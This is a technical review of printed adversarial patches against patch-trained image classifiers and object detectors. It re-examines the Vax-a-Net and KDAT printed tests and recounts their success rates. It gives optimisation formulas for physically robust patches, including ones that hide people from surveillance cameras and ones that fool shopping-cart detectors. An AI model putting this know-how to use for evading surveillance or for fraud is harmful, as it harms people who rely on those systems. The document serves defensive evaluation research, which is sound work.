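# Printed and photographed patches against patch-adversarially-trained detectors and classifiers

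## Adversarial patches, patch training and the step from image file to photograph

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that an attacker optimises so that a computer vision model misreads any scene containing it. Most of the models attacked are classifiers, which give a whole image one label, or detectors, which draw boxes around objects and attach a label and a confidence score to each box. A patch can make a classifier choose a wrong label, and it can make a detector miss a real object or report one that isn't there. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker from a standard colour printer, placed on a table next to a banana. Before the sticker was added, VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph of the table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker in view, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

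One defence against adversarial patches is to train the model on correctly labelled images that contain them. These patch-trained models are far more robust than ordinary ones when researchers paste patches into image files. Very few researchers have tested patch-trained models on photographs of printed patches, and a patch that has been printed and photographed is rather different from a pasted one.

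### Making a patch

To a model, an image is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the patched image as

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ holds the pixel values of the patch, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch is and 0 everywhere else, so the patch replaces the image inside the mask and changes nothing outside it. Older adversarial examples instead alter every pixel, by too little for a person to notice. On CIFAR10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, Rao and colleagues used 8×8 patches. Each patch covers 6.25% of the image and gives the attacker 192 numbers to adjust.

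An attacker who has the model's weights can find the patch's pixel values by gradient ascent on the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker computes how a small change in each patch pixel would affect the loss, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Rao and colleagues do this for one image at a time, and they also shift the patch by two pixels at each step if that raises the loss further.

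The result is an image-specific patch, tuned to one particular background. It makes a strong attack inside a file but a poor printed object, since no camera will ever reproduce that background exactly. Brown and colleagues instead optimised a universal patch, one pattern meant to work in any scene:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

The operator $A$ takes the patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result at location $l$ in image $x$. The symbol $\hat{y}$ stands for the label the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over many images, transformations and locations. Because a universal patch has to work across all of these, it must be considerably larger than one made for a single known image.

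### Training on patches

Patch training turns the attack into one half of a min-max problem. In Rao and colleagues' version, the developer looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m,\delta} L(f(\tilde{x};w),y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;w),y)\right]\right\}$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most harmful patch against the current weights. The outer minimum is the ordinary business of training, which adjusts the weights to bring the loss back down. The second term keeps the model accurate on images without patches.

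In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs 25 steps of gradient ascent to put fresh patches on half of them, leaves the other half clean, and updates the weights once on the whole batch. The search matters, because when Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 model on patches filled with random values, their strongest attack still succeeded on almost every image. Their best patch-trained model had an error rate of 45.1% under the same attack, and a slightly lower error rate on clean images than a normally trained model (8.8% against 9.7%).

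The 45.1% figure applies only to one particular attack. Another of their models, trained on randomly placed patches, erred on 16.4% of images when the attacker took 10 optimisation steps and on 57.2% with 1,000 steps. A robustness figure therefore means little without the effort behind the attack, even when the patches are purely digital.

Universal patches make the inner search much more expensive. In the formula above the maximum sits inside the average, so each image gets its own patch and the search needs only that image. For a universal patch the order flips:

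$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,F(x,\xi,r),y)\right]$$

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) sets out this objective, with $\theta$ for the weights, $\xi$ for the patch and $F$ for the operation that pastes it at a random position $r$. One patch now has to work well on average over the whole dataset, and finding it takes many steps over many images. The best patch also depends on the weights, which change at every update, so in principle the search has to start again each time. Metzen and colleagues used 2,500 steps per attack when they tested their finished models. Running that attack inside every weight update would multiply the computation needed for training by more than a thousand.

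Developers therefore use shortcuts. They can compute patches for a few snapshots of the model and reuse them, but the model may learn to resist only those patches. Or they can carry one patch through training and adjust it a little at each update. Metzen and colleagues tested a model trained in this second way on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It kept 41% accuracy against patches that the attacker had started from random noise, and 9% against patches started from a piece of a real image. Their own method carries 1,000 patches through training and adapts them with five gradient steps at a time. Training took about two days on one graphics processor instead of 11 hours, and accuracy stayed at 53% under the worst of their attacks, all of which were digital.

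### From image file to photograph

Several things happen to a patch between the file and the model, and most of them destroy information.

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a file can specify, and it replaces the rest with the nearest ones it has. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median colour error was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed set was about 46% less colourful overall. When they restricted the optimiser to the measured colours from the start, the patch became more effective against three of six image-segmentation models and less effective against some other models. Printing seems to weaken a patch largely because colours shift after the optimisation has finished, which an attacker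 can avoid by measuring the printer beforehand.

The paper and the lighting alter the pattern next. The paper reflects only part of the light that falls on it, and a glossy surface adds highlights that wash out the pattern underneath. Stronger or weaker light scales all the pixel values up or down, while a warm or cold lamp scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. These changes are fairly smooth, and attacks tend to survive them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested changes in brightness and contrast on digital images with small perturbations across the whole image. These changes undid fewer than 5% of the attacks for two of the three attack methods and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% for the iterative methods. Patches are much coarser and stronger than those perturbations, so the percentages will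 not carry over, but brightness and contrast changes plausibly still undo fewer attacks than blur, noise and compression do.

Distance and the lens decide how many pixels the patch gets. An object of width $L$ at distance $d$, seen through a lens with focal length $f$ (measured in pixels), covers

$$L_{\mathrm{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels. In Shrestha and colleagues' main setting, a patch 2 metres wide, stored as a grid of 256×256 cells, ends up about 36 pixels wide in the aerial image. Each image pixel then averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells, and any pattern finer than that is gone. Viewing the patch at an angle squeezes it in one direction as well: at 60 degrees it keeps half its width, at 70 degrees about a third. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that this mixing of neighbouring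 colours happens again whenever software resizes the photograph to fit the model's input.

When the patch is photographed, poor focus and movement blur it, the sensor adds random noise, and the camera's software adjusts colour and contrast before saving the file. Compression then discards some of the remaining fine detail. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise attack papers for overlooking this stage, and they tested their own patches on two cameras and four smartphones. Capture affects the surroundings as well as the patch, so a patch pasted into an existing photograph is sharper and cleaner than everything around it. For this reason, *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, simulates capture on the whole composited image.

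An adversarial patch can lose most of its effect between image file and photograph. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches for five objects and two undefended detectors, then tested each patch both digitally and in print. The detectors' mean confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image and 0.90 with the same patch printed, even though the patches came from an industrial printer and the camera was only half a metre away. The researchers used a software library's default attack settings, so a better-prepared attacker would probably lose less.

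Printing can also change which attack works best. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips were more effective than the roof patch in the image files but less effective outdoors.

### Preparing a patch for the camera

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising a pattern for one exact view, the attacker optimises its average effect over a distribution $T$ of simulated views:

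$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image or surface texture, $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $t$ is a randomly drawn transformation. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original. Patch attacks usually drop this term, which leaves essentially the formula of Brown and colleagues. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from new transformations drawn at every gradient step.

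For objects they meant to manufacture, Athalye and colleagues varied brightness from half to double and scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 to cover printing errors, as well as changing position, rotation and distance. They then 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside $T$, however. Brown and colleagues advised readers trying their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

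Attacks on detectors usually add two penalties. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that hides the person holding it, by minimising

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The last term is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. The other two are the non-printability score and the total variation:

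$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c| \qquad L_{tv}=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{(p-p_{\downarrow})^2+(p-p_{\rightarrow})^2}$$

The first term measures how far each patch pixel $p$ lies from the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones. The second term grows as each pixel differs more from the one below it, $p_{\downarrow}$, and the one to its right, $p_{\rightarrow}$, so it favours smooth patterns that a lens and a sensor can still resolve. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack strength the optimiser gives up to reduce each term. The accuracy of the printability score depends on how well $C$ matches the printer's colours, but according to Shrestha and colleagues most papers use a generic list instead of measuring their printer.

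### Kinds of test

Tests of a patch-trained model differ in how the patch gets into the image. In a digital test, the researcher pastes it into the file. In a rendered test, software first warps and relights it to match a real photograph or a 3D scene. Shrestha and colleagues write this as a small extension of the patch formula,

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\odot x + \alpha\odot C(T(\delta))$$

where $T$ now stands for the warp that fits the patch to a surface, $C$ imitates printing and lighting, and $\alpha$ is a mask with soft edges (their version also limits the patch's colours and detail beforehand). In a printed test there is no formula, since the researcher prints the patch and takes a picture. Papers often call an attack "physically realizable" when someone could carry it out with a real object. Many such attacks have only ever existed as files.

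Tests also differ in which model the patch was made for. Some use a fixed patch, which was made for another model, usually the undefended one, and is applied unchanged to the defended model. Others use a re-optimised patch, which comes from a new search using the defended model's weights.

| | Digital test | Rendered test | Printed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed patch** | Paste an existing patch into the file | Warp and relight an existing patch to fit the scene | Print an existing patch and photograph it |
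| **Re-optimised patch** | Optimise a new patch on the defended model, then paste it | Optimise a new patch on the defended model, then warp and relight it | Optimise a new patch on the defended model, then print and photograph it |

The error rates from Rao and colleagues and from Metzen and colleagues belong in the lower left cell. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a test that belongs in the upper middle cell. It keeps one patch unchanged in a reconstruction of a real scene while varying the viewing conditions.

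Withstanding a fixed patch is a fairly easy test, because patches often lose their effect on a model other than the one they were made for, whether or not that model is defended. Thys and colleagues found that their patches transferred poorly to detectors with a completely different architecture. An attacker who can obtain the defended model would make a new patch for it.

### Counting success

Suppose a detector finds nine of the ten stop signs in a test set before patches are added, with no false alarms. With patches, it finds five of those nine and draws one box where there is no object.

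The false negative rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses. It rises from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10, or 50%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets what they want, but papers calculate it differently. It is also 50% if all ten signs are counted. Shrestha and colleagues count only objects that the model found before the attack, which gives 4 out of 9, or 44%. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. The 3D-printed turtle was classified as "rifle" in 82% of photographs and as some other wrong class in a further 16%, so the success rate is 82% if the goal is "rifle" and 98% if any wrong class counts.

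Average precision (AP) takes the confidence scores into account. The detector's boxes are ranked from most to least confident, and each correct box is given the share of boxes up to and including it that are correct. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real objects. Without the patch, the nine correct boxes give an AP of 0.90. With the patch, if the false box is the third most confident, the AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/6)/10, or 0.44. If the false box comes first, the AP drops to about 0.36, while the false negative rate stays at 50%. Some benchmarks smooth the curve before averaging, which shifts the numbers a little. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

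How well a defence appears to work can depend on the metric. Metzen and colleagues also trained traffic-light detectors, one of them with the single-patch shortcut. Under attack, that detector's mean recall, the share of real lights found, fell only from 0.47 to 0.45, but its mAP fell from 0.41 to 0.26 because the patch made it report traffic lights that did not exist.

Any patch may hide an object simply by covering part of it, so a careful test includes a control patch of the same size. Thys and colleagues found that recall fell from 100% to 87% when they pasted a square of random noise onto people, and to 26% when they used their optimised patch.

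## Photographs of one printed patch shown to a patch-trained classifier

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, trained three image classifiers to resist patches. They then tested one of them on photographs of a printed patch placed on or near real objects. The patch-trained classifier mostly resisted the patch, giving the attacker's label to 5 of 126 photographs, while the undefended version gave it to 84. The test is small, though, and the paper's success rates leave out every photograph given a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's.

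### Training against a patch generator

Optimising one universal patch takes several minutes with existing methods, so Gittings and colleagues trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce patches in less than a second. The generator $G$ takes random numbers $z$ and a target class $c$ and outputs a patch of 64×64 pixels. New random numbers give a new patch for the same class, so they don't need to store a large collection of patches the way Metzen and colleagues do.

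Software then trims the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image area and pastes it at a random position. This is EOT, moved inside the training loop. If $\tilde{x}=A(G(z,c),x,l,t)$ stands for the patched image, with $A$ the pasting operator of Brown and colleagues, the generator learns by minimising

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\left[J(f(\tilde{x}),c)\right]$$

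The average runs over all the random choices. The cross-entropy loss $J$ is small when the classifier $f$ gives a high probability to the label after the comma, which here is the attacker's target. The classifier minimises a different loss:

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}\left[J(f(\tilde{x}),y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[J(f(x),y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(f(w),c)\right]$$

The first term rewards the correct label $y$ on patched images, and the second rewards it on clean ones. In the third term, $w$ is an ordinary photograph of the target class. The generated patches look like garish, abstract versions of their targets, so a classifier could resist "potpie" patches by never using the label "potpie". The third term, which the researchers gave a weight $\lambda$ of 2, penalises that.

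This differs slightly from the min-max problem that Rao and colleagues solve, because the classifier is trained against the average patch from the generator instead of the worst patch for its current weights. The classifier may therefore stay weak against patches that the generator never learns to make.

Training starts from a classifier that already works. Only the generator is trained for the first 500 epochs, after which its patches succeed about 80% of the time. Training then alternates between the two networks with each batch, using a learning rate for the classifier 5,000 times smaller than the generator's. The whole process takes two to three hours on one graphics card and doesn't slow down the finished classifier. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse also used this kind of training on detectors in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*.

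The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images. For VGG-19, one of the three classifiers, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.5% over all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the ten classes used as targets in the main tests, it rose from 61.6% to 90.8%, so the defended model had not learned to avoid those labels. This larger gain is probably due to the third term, which gives the classifier a lot of extra training on the ten classes.

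### Digital results for VGG-19

For the digital tests, the researchers pasted one patch into each of 50,000 ImageNet test images, at a random position and rotated by up to 22.5 degrees. They made these patches with the method of Brown and colleagues, which optimises the pixels directly, rather than with their own generator. The defended model was therefore tested on patches from a method not used in its training.

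| Model and patch | Patch area | Target label | Correct label | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10% | 91.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Undefended | 25% | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Defended, fixed patch | 10% | 1.2% | 64.2% | 34.6% |
| Defended, fixed patch | 25% | 3.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Defended, re-optimised patch | 10% | 5.3% | 41.0% | 53.7% |
| Defended, re-optimised patch | 25% | 38.5% | 14.7% | 46.8% |

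The target and correct shares come from the paper, and the last column is the remainder. The "target label" column is the attack success rate as Gittings and colleagues define it for digital tests, with every attacked image in the denominator.

When the attacker needs one particular label, the defence appears to stop almost all fixed patches. Re-optimising the patch changes little when it covers 10% of the image, but at 25% it raises the attack's success rate about twelvefold. A second attack method, which keeps the patch closer to natural image textures, gave almost the same pattern. Its success rates at 10% and 25% of the image area were 1.0% and 3.5% for fixed patches, and 7.5% and 35.3% for re-optimised ones. The other two classifiers were also much more vulnerable to large patches that were re-optimised than to large fixed ones.

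An attacker who needs only a misclassification, whatever the label, succeeds far more often than these rates indicate. The small re-optimised patch produced its target label on only 5.3% of images, but the defended model misclassified 59% of the images. Not all of these errors are due to the patch's adversarial pattern, because the model also misclassifies more than a quarter of clean images and a patch can cover the detail that identifies an object.

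### The printed patch

For the printed test, the researchers used Brown and colleagues' method to make one patch with "potpie" as its target. They placed it on or around objects from 47 ImageNet classes and took 126 photographs with a Google Pixel 2 phone. The 50 photographs in the paper's supplement mostly show household or office items, such as keyboards, purses, microwaves and frying pans. Both versions of VGG-19 then classified the photographs.

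| Label given | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| "Potpie" | 84 (66.7%) | 5 (4.0%) |
| Correct class | 9 (7.1%) | 71 (56.3%) |
| Any other class | 33 (26.2%) | 50 (39.7%) |
| Published attack success rate | 90.3% | 6.6% |

The published rates divide the "potpie" count by the sum of the "potpie" and correct counts, which gives 84 of 93 for the undefended model and 5 of 76 for the defended one. This leaves out 33 photographs for the undefended model and 50 for the defended one. The digital rates in the same paper use all images, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. When all photographs are counted, the printed patch was noticeably weaker than the pasted ones, reaching its target on the undefended model 66.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a small pasted patch. The published method puts the printed patch at 90.3%, which makes the two look almost identical.

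In the recount, the attacker's success rate against the defended model drops from 6.6% to 4.0%, but the defended model classified only 56% of the photographs correctly, which the published figure does not show.

The improvement is hard to doubt because both models classified the same photographs, so differences in lighting or framing can't explain it. At least 79 of the 84 photographs that the undefended model labelled "potpie" got a different label from the defended one, and at least 62 photographs went from a wrong label to the correct one. The 56% lies between the digital results for fixed patches, which were 64.2% when the patch covered a tenth of the image and 49.5% when it covered a quarter. For this one patch, the digital test was a fair guide to the printed result. The match could be partly luck, because the paper doesn't give the size of the patch in the photographs and these objects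 may be easier or harder to recognise than ImageNet's.

The 50 photographs with a third label are harder to interpret. The researchers report no photographs of the same scenes without the patch, so the errors it caused can't be separated from those the model would have made anyway. At its 27.5% error rate on clean ImageNet images, the defended VGG-19 would have mislabeled about 35 of the 126 photographs without the patch. The error rate can be higher on everyday scenes, since a picture of a keyboard on a desk in front of a monitor contains three ImageNet classes and only one counts as correct.

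Photographing each scene twice, with and without the patch, would have solved most of this. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) did so for an undefended classifier, using 75 pairs of photographs of signs. The classifier was right on 67 of the clean photographs and 34 of the patched ones. Without the clean photographs, a reader would have blamed the patch for all 41 errors on the patched ones, even though the classifier made 8 errors on the clean ones.

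### Five photographs out of 76

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate, a standard choice for small proportions, is 2.8% to 14.5% for 5 successes in 76 photographs and 1.7% to 9.0% for 5 in 126. Both intervals assume that each photograph is an independent trial, but these photographs were not independent.

There were 126 photographs but only 47 classes of object, or about 2.7 photographs per class. Gittings and colleagues list the class of each of the 50 photographs in their supplement. These cover just 26 classes, 20 of which appear more than once, with keyboards and purses appearing four times each. Two pictures of the same keyboard under the same lamp will tend to fool a classifier together or not at all. A common correction for such clusters is

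$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of photographs, $m$ the number per cluster and $\rho$ the correlation between photographs in the same cluster. Nobody has measured $\rho$ here. If it were 0.5, the 76 photographs would be worth about 41 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 18%.

Even the wider interval applies only to this patch, the only one tested. Metzen and colleagues found that patches for the same model can differ enormously in strength when the starting pattern changes. A second "potpie" patch might have fooled the defended VGG-19 far more often or not at all.

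The choice of "potpie" may also have favoured the defence. It is one of the ten target classes in the main tests, and the supplement lists it as a target for both the ten-class and the fifty-class generator. The defended model had therefore almost certainly trained on many "potpie" patches, though not on this one. It is difficult to say how much that helped. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) gives an extreme example of training that fails to carry over. Face-recognition models trained on images with one sticker became better at resisting that sticker, but their fooling rate with a different sticker changed by at most 3.06%. A generator offers much more variety than a single sticker, and the digital results show that training with one also protects against patches from other methods. The printed test doesn't include a patch for a class outside the training set.

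### The network, the distance and the light

The paper describes the patch as made "to attack a VGG network" but doesn't specify which one, though it was very probably the undefended model. Both models were shown the same patch, and it fooled the undefended model in two thirds of the photographs. A patch made for the defended model would be unlikely to do that, because the training records show that the generator's patches became less effective against the undefended model as the defended model's weights diverged from it.

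The test therefore used a fixed, printed patch, which puts it in the upper right cell of the table in the previous section. In the digital tests, re-optimising the patch raised the success rate from 1.2% to 5.3% for small patches and from 3.1% to 38.5% for large ones, so the patch's size in the picture matters a great deal, and that size depends on the camera's distance. A patch that fills 10% of a photograph taken from one metre fills 25% of one taken from about 63 centimetres. If the digital results carry over to print, an attacker with a re-optimised patch might rarely succeed from across a room but succeed much more often at arm's length.

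Gittings and colleagues do not report the distance, angle or lighting of their photographs, and nothing suggests that they varied these systematically. We therefore cannot tell whether the five "potpie" photographs were close-ups, or whether the 71 correct ones include many in which the patch was small, tilted or badly lit. A more systematic test needn't be larger. *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) used only 80 photographs to cover four products from five angles and four distances, between 30 centimetres and one metre. It tested the image-recognition systems of two Chinese shopping platforms, but no patch-trained model. Printed patches stuck on the products reduced accuracy from 100% to 56% on one platform and from 95% to 55% on the other.

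### Faces, road signs and sticky notes

No other test appears to have used a printed copy of a fixed, optimised patch against a patch-trained classifier. Several studies of face and road-sign recognition are similar, but each lacks either the printed patch or the patch training.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) trains classifiers on rectangular adversarial patches but does not test them against printed attacks. Its attacks on face recognition are adversarial patterns in the shape of spectacle frames, covering 6.5% of the pixels. Classifiers trained by the older method, on faint noise across the whole image, kept less than 40% accuracy against strong versions of this attack. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) credits the patch training with much greater robustness to "physical attacks", namely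 the spectacle frames and stickers on stop signs. But the researchers computed these attacks on images from existing datasets, so the results are digital.

A year earlier, *DARTS* (2018) reported a similar kind of evidence for road signs. Training on whole-image noise cut the success rate of one attack from 36.65% to 2.47%. The physical conditions were simulated, and the training images contained no patches.

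*Adversarial Mask* (2021) tested printed masks, but not on a patch-trained model. Thirty volunteers walked down a corridor past a security camera, wearing face masks printed with an adversarial pattern. The face-recognition system identified them in 5.7% of the frames in which it detected a face, compared with 53.0% when they wore ordinary blue masks. The researchers proposed adversarial training as a countermeasure but tested only a different one, in which software covers the mask in the picture with an image of a blue mask. That raised recognition to 57.3%. Because the researchers already had the videos, testing a patch-trained model on them would have taken little extra work.

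Some classifier defences that clean up the image instead of changing the model's weights have also been tested on printed patches. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) locates the patch and restores the area around it, and its printed tests vary both angle and distance. *Jujutsu* (2021) also finds the suspicious area, then masks part of it and fills in the gaps. With half of the area masked, it reached 95% accuracy on video frames of a printed patch. Masking a small part was enough to neutralise the printed patch in most frames, while pasted patches needed more. The researchers think the printed pattern is more fragile. If so, a fixed printed patch is easier to defend against than the same patch in a digital file, for *Vax-a-Net* as well.

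The closest later test of a retrained classifier used handwritten labels. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake a cat for a dog if someone puts a note saying "dog" next to the cat. To correct this, *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on image files with wrong class names pasted over them in three fonts and eight colours, while keeping the correct labels. The final weights were a mixture of the original and fine-tuned weights. Annotators then wrote wrong names on sticky notes, stuck them on real objects and took 110 photographs, including one of an artichoke labelled "pineapple". None of the objects or written names matched a class in the fine-tuning data. For the largest model, accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

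This is good evidence that training on pasted images can protect a model from real objects in photographs, even when the real objects look different from the training examples. However, writing may be an unusually favourable case. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 models in which pasted text and real handwriting had very similar effects. Letters have thick strokes and few colours, so photographing them probably degrades them less than it degrades an optimised pattern. The sticky-note test was also scored more leniently than the "potpie" test, because the model chose only between the object's real name and the word on the note, and guessing would have been right half the time. In addition, no one searched for the words, handwriting or positions that would work best against the retrained model.

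## Photographs of printed patches shown to patch-trained detectors

Patch-trained detectors have a mixed record against printed patches. On photographs of supermarket products, one kept far more of its accuracy than the undefended version, while another scored well below the undefended version. On photographs that volunteers took in public places, printed patches fooled a patch-trained detector slightly more often than an undefended one. Both tests were small and used fixed patches.

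### Matching the clean response

*KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a detector to give the same output whether or not the image contains a patch. The method copies an ordinary trained detector and freezes the copy's weights. During training, the frozen copy processes a clean image while the original processes the same image with patches added. Each update brings the original's outputs closer to the copy's. The architecture stays the same, so the detector runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

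Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L=\alpha_1L_{OD}+\alpha_2L_{FM}+\alpha_3L_{CLS}+\alpha_4L_{FA}$$

The detection loss $L_{OD}$ is the usual penalty for wrong boxes and labels, and it is the only one that needs the correct labels. The other three compare the two detectors at different stages of processing and have roughly the same form:

$$L_k=B\,\lVert S_k(x)-T_k(x)\rVert_p+\frac{A}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert S_k(\tilde{x}_j)-T_k(x)\rVert_p$$

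$S_k$ is the output of the trained detector at stage $k$, $T_k$ is the frozen copy's output at the same stage, and $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_n$ are patched versions of the clean image $x$. The double bars denote the distance between two outputs. The term with weight $B$ stops the detector from drifting on clean images, and the term with weight $A$ pulls its response to patched images towards the clean response.

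The feature-map loss $L_{FM}$ compares the detectors' internal features for the image. Since the patch hides part of the scene, the trained detector can't reproduce the features behind it. For patched images, the frozen copy therefore processes a version with a plain black patch in the same place, which teaches the trained detector to ignore the patch. The classification loss $L_{CLS}$ compares the detectors' class probabilities for boxes that cover the same area.

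The last loss, $L_{FA}$, depends on the type of detector. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each region. For this detector, $L_{FA}$ compares the scores for whether a region contains any object.

The four losses overlap a good deal. Levi and colleagues tested a second detector, DETR, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, removing one loss at a time. The mAP on digitally patched images was 0.330 without defence and 0.457 with all four losses. It stayed at 0.452 or higher whichever loss was missing, so the method kept nearly all of its benefit even without correct labels.

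### Patches on supermarket products

The printed test uses Superstore, a dataset that Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) photographed for *X-Detect* with two webcams on a shopping cart. The worry is that a shopper could stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine and have the cart's detector register it as a carton of milk. The dataset has 2,200 images of 20 products. According to Levi and colleagues, 80 of the 1,600 training images and 30 of the 600 test images show products with printed patches.

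They compared their method with several others, all on Faster R-CNN. One was ordinary adversarial training, in which the detector trains on attacked images with the correct labels. Another was AD-YOLO, from *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which adds "patch" to the classes the detector learns to find. A box counts as correct here if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

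| Detector | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.969 | 0.568 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training | 0.946 | 0.313 | 0.633 |
| AD-YOLO | 0.927 | 0.537 | 0.390 |
| KDAT | 0.956 | 0.788 | 0.168 |

KDAT gained 22 points on attacked photographs and lost about one on clean ones. Adversarial training did much worse than no defence on attacked photographs, but its clean score fell by only two points, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the result. AD-YOLO's accuracy fell about as much from clean to attacked photographs as the undefended detector's did, so it seems to have made almost no difference to the effect of the patches in this test.

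These differences only roughly measure the damage done by the patches. Superstore has no clean photographs of the scenes that appear with patches, so the clean and attacked scores come from different pictures. KDAT's training needs pairs of clean and attacked images, so Levi and colleagues masked the patch in each of the 80 attacked training photographs and used the result as the clean image. They think this explains the small loss in KDAT's clean score.

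### About 20 photographs and perhaps 17 patches

Levi and colleagues used a third of the test images to choose each method's settings and the rest for the final scores. If they split the attacked photographs the same way, the scores in the "attacked" column come from about 20 photographs.

With so few photographs, a single one can change the mAP noticeably. If there were one photograph of each of the 20 products, each photograph could change it by up to five points. KDAT's lead over the undefended detector would then come from four or five photographs, and adversarial training's deficit from about five. A photograph's actual weight depends on how many attacked photographs show the same product, because mAP counts every product equally. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

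The patches were made with DPatch, an established attack on detectors, and targeted the undefended Faster R-CNN. This was therefore a printed test with fixed patches, like the "potpie" test in *Vax-a-Net*.

A more serious concern is that the same printed patches may appear in both the training and the test photographs. Levi and colleagues don't say whether they do. Hofman and colleagues made 17 patches for the shopping cart, and Superstore's attacked photographs probably show some or all of these. If someone divided the 110 attacked photographs at random, with all 17 patches equally common, the chance that a particular patch was missing from the training photographs would be

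$$\left(\frac{16}{17}\right)^{80}\approx 0.008$$

or less than 1%. Almost every test photograph would then show a patch that the detector had already trained on, stuck to a familiar product in the same cart. KDAT's score would still be useful to a shop that knows which patches are in circulation, but it would be weak evidence about a new patch.

Digital results suggest that KDAT generalises to some new patches. Levi and colleagues also trained it with three ready-made patches pasted onto people in INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and then tested it with seven others. Its average precision was 21 to 52 points higher than the undefended detector's, depending on the patch. Four of the seven new patches were the printable ones from Thys and colleagues, but this test used only their image files.

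On Superstore, KDAT used photographs of printed patches for training rather than digitally pasted patches. The result is therefore evidence that training on printed patches can help against printed patches, but it doesn't show whether a detector trained only on digitally pasted patches would have done as well.

### Why adversarial training did worse than no defence

"Adversarial training" can mean training on patches or on faint noise across the whole image, and there would be little reason to expect a detector trained on noise to resist patches. Levi and colleagues took their settings from *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), which defines its attack as a search over the pixels of a square patch.

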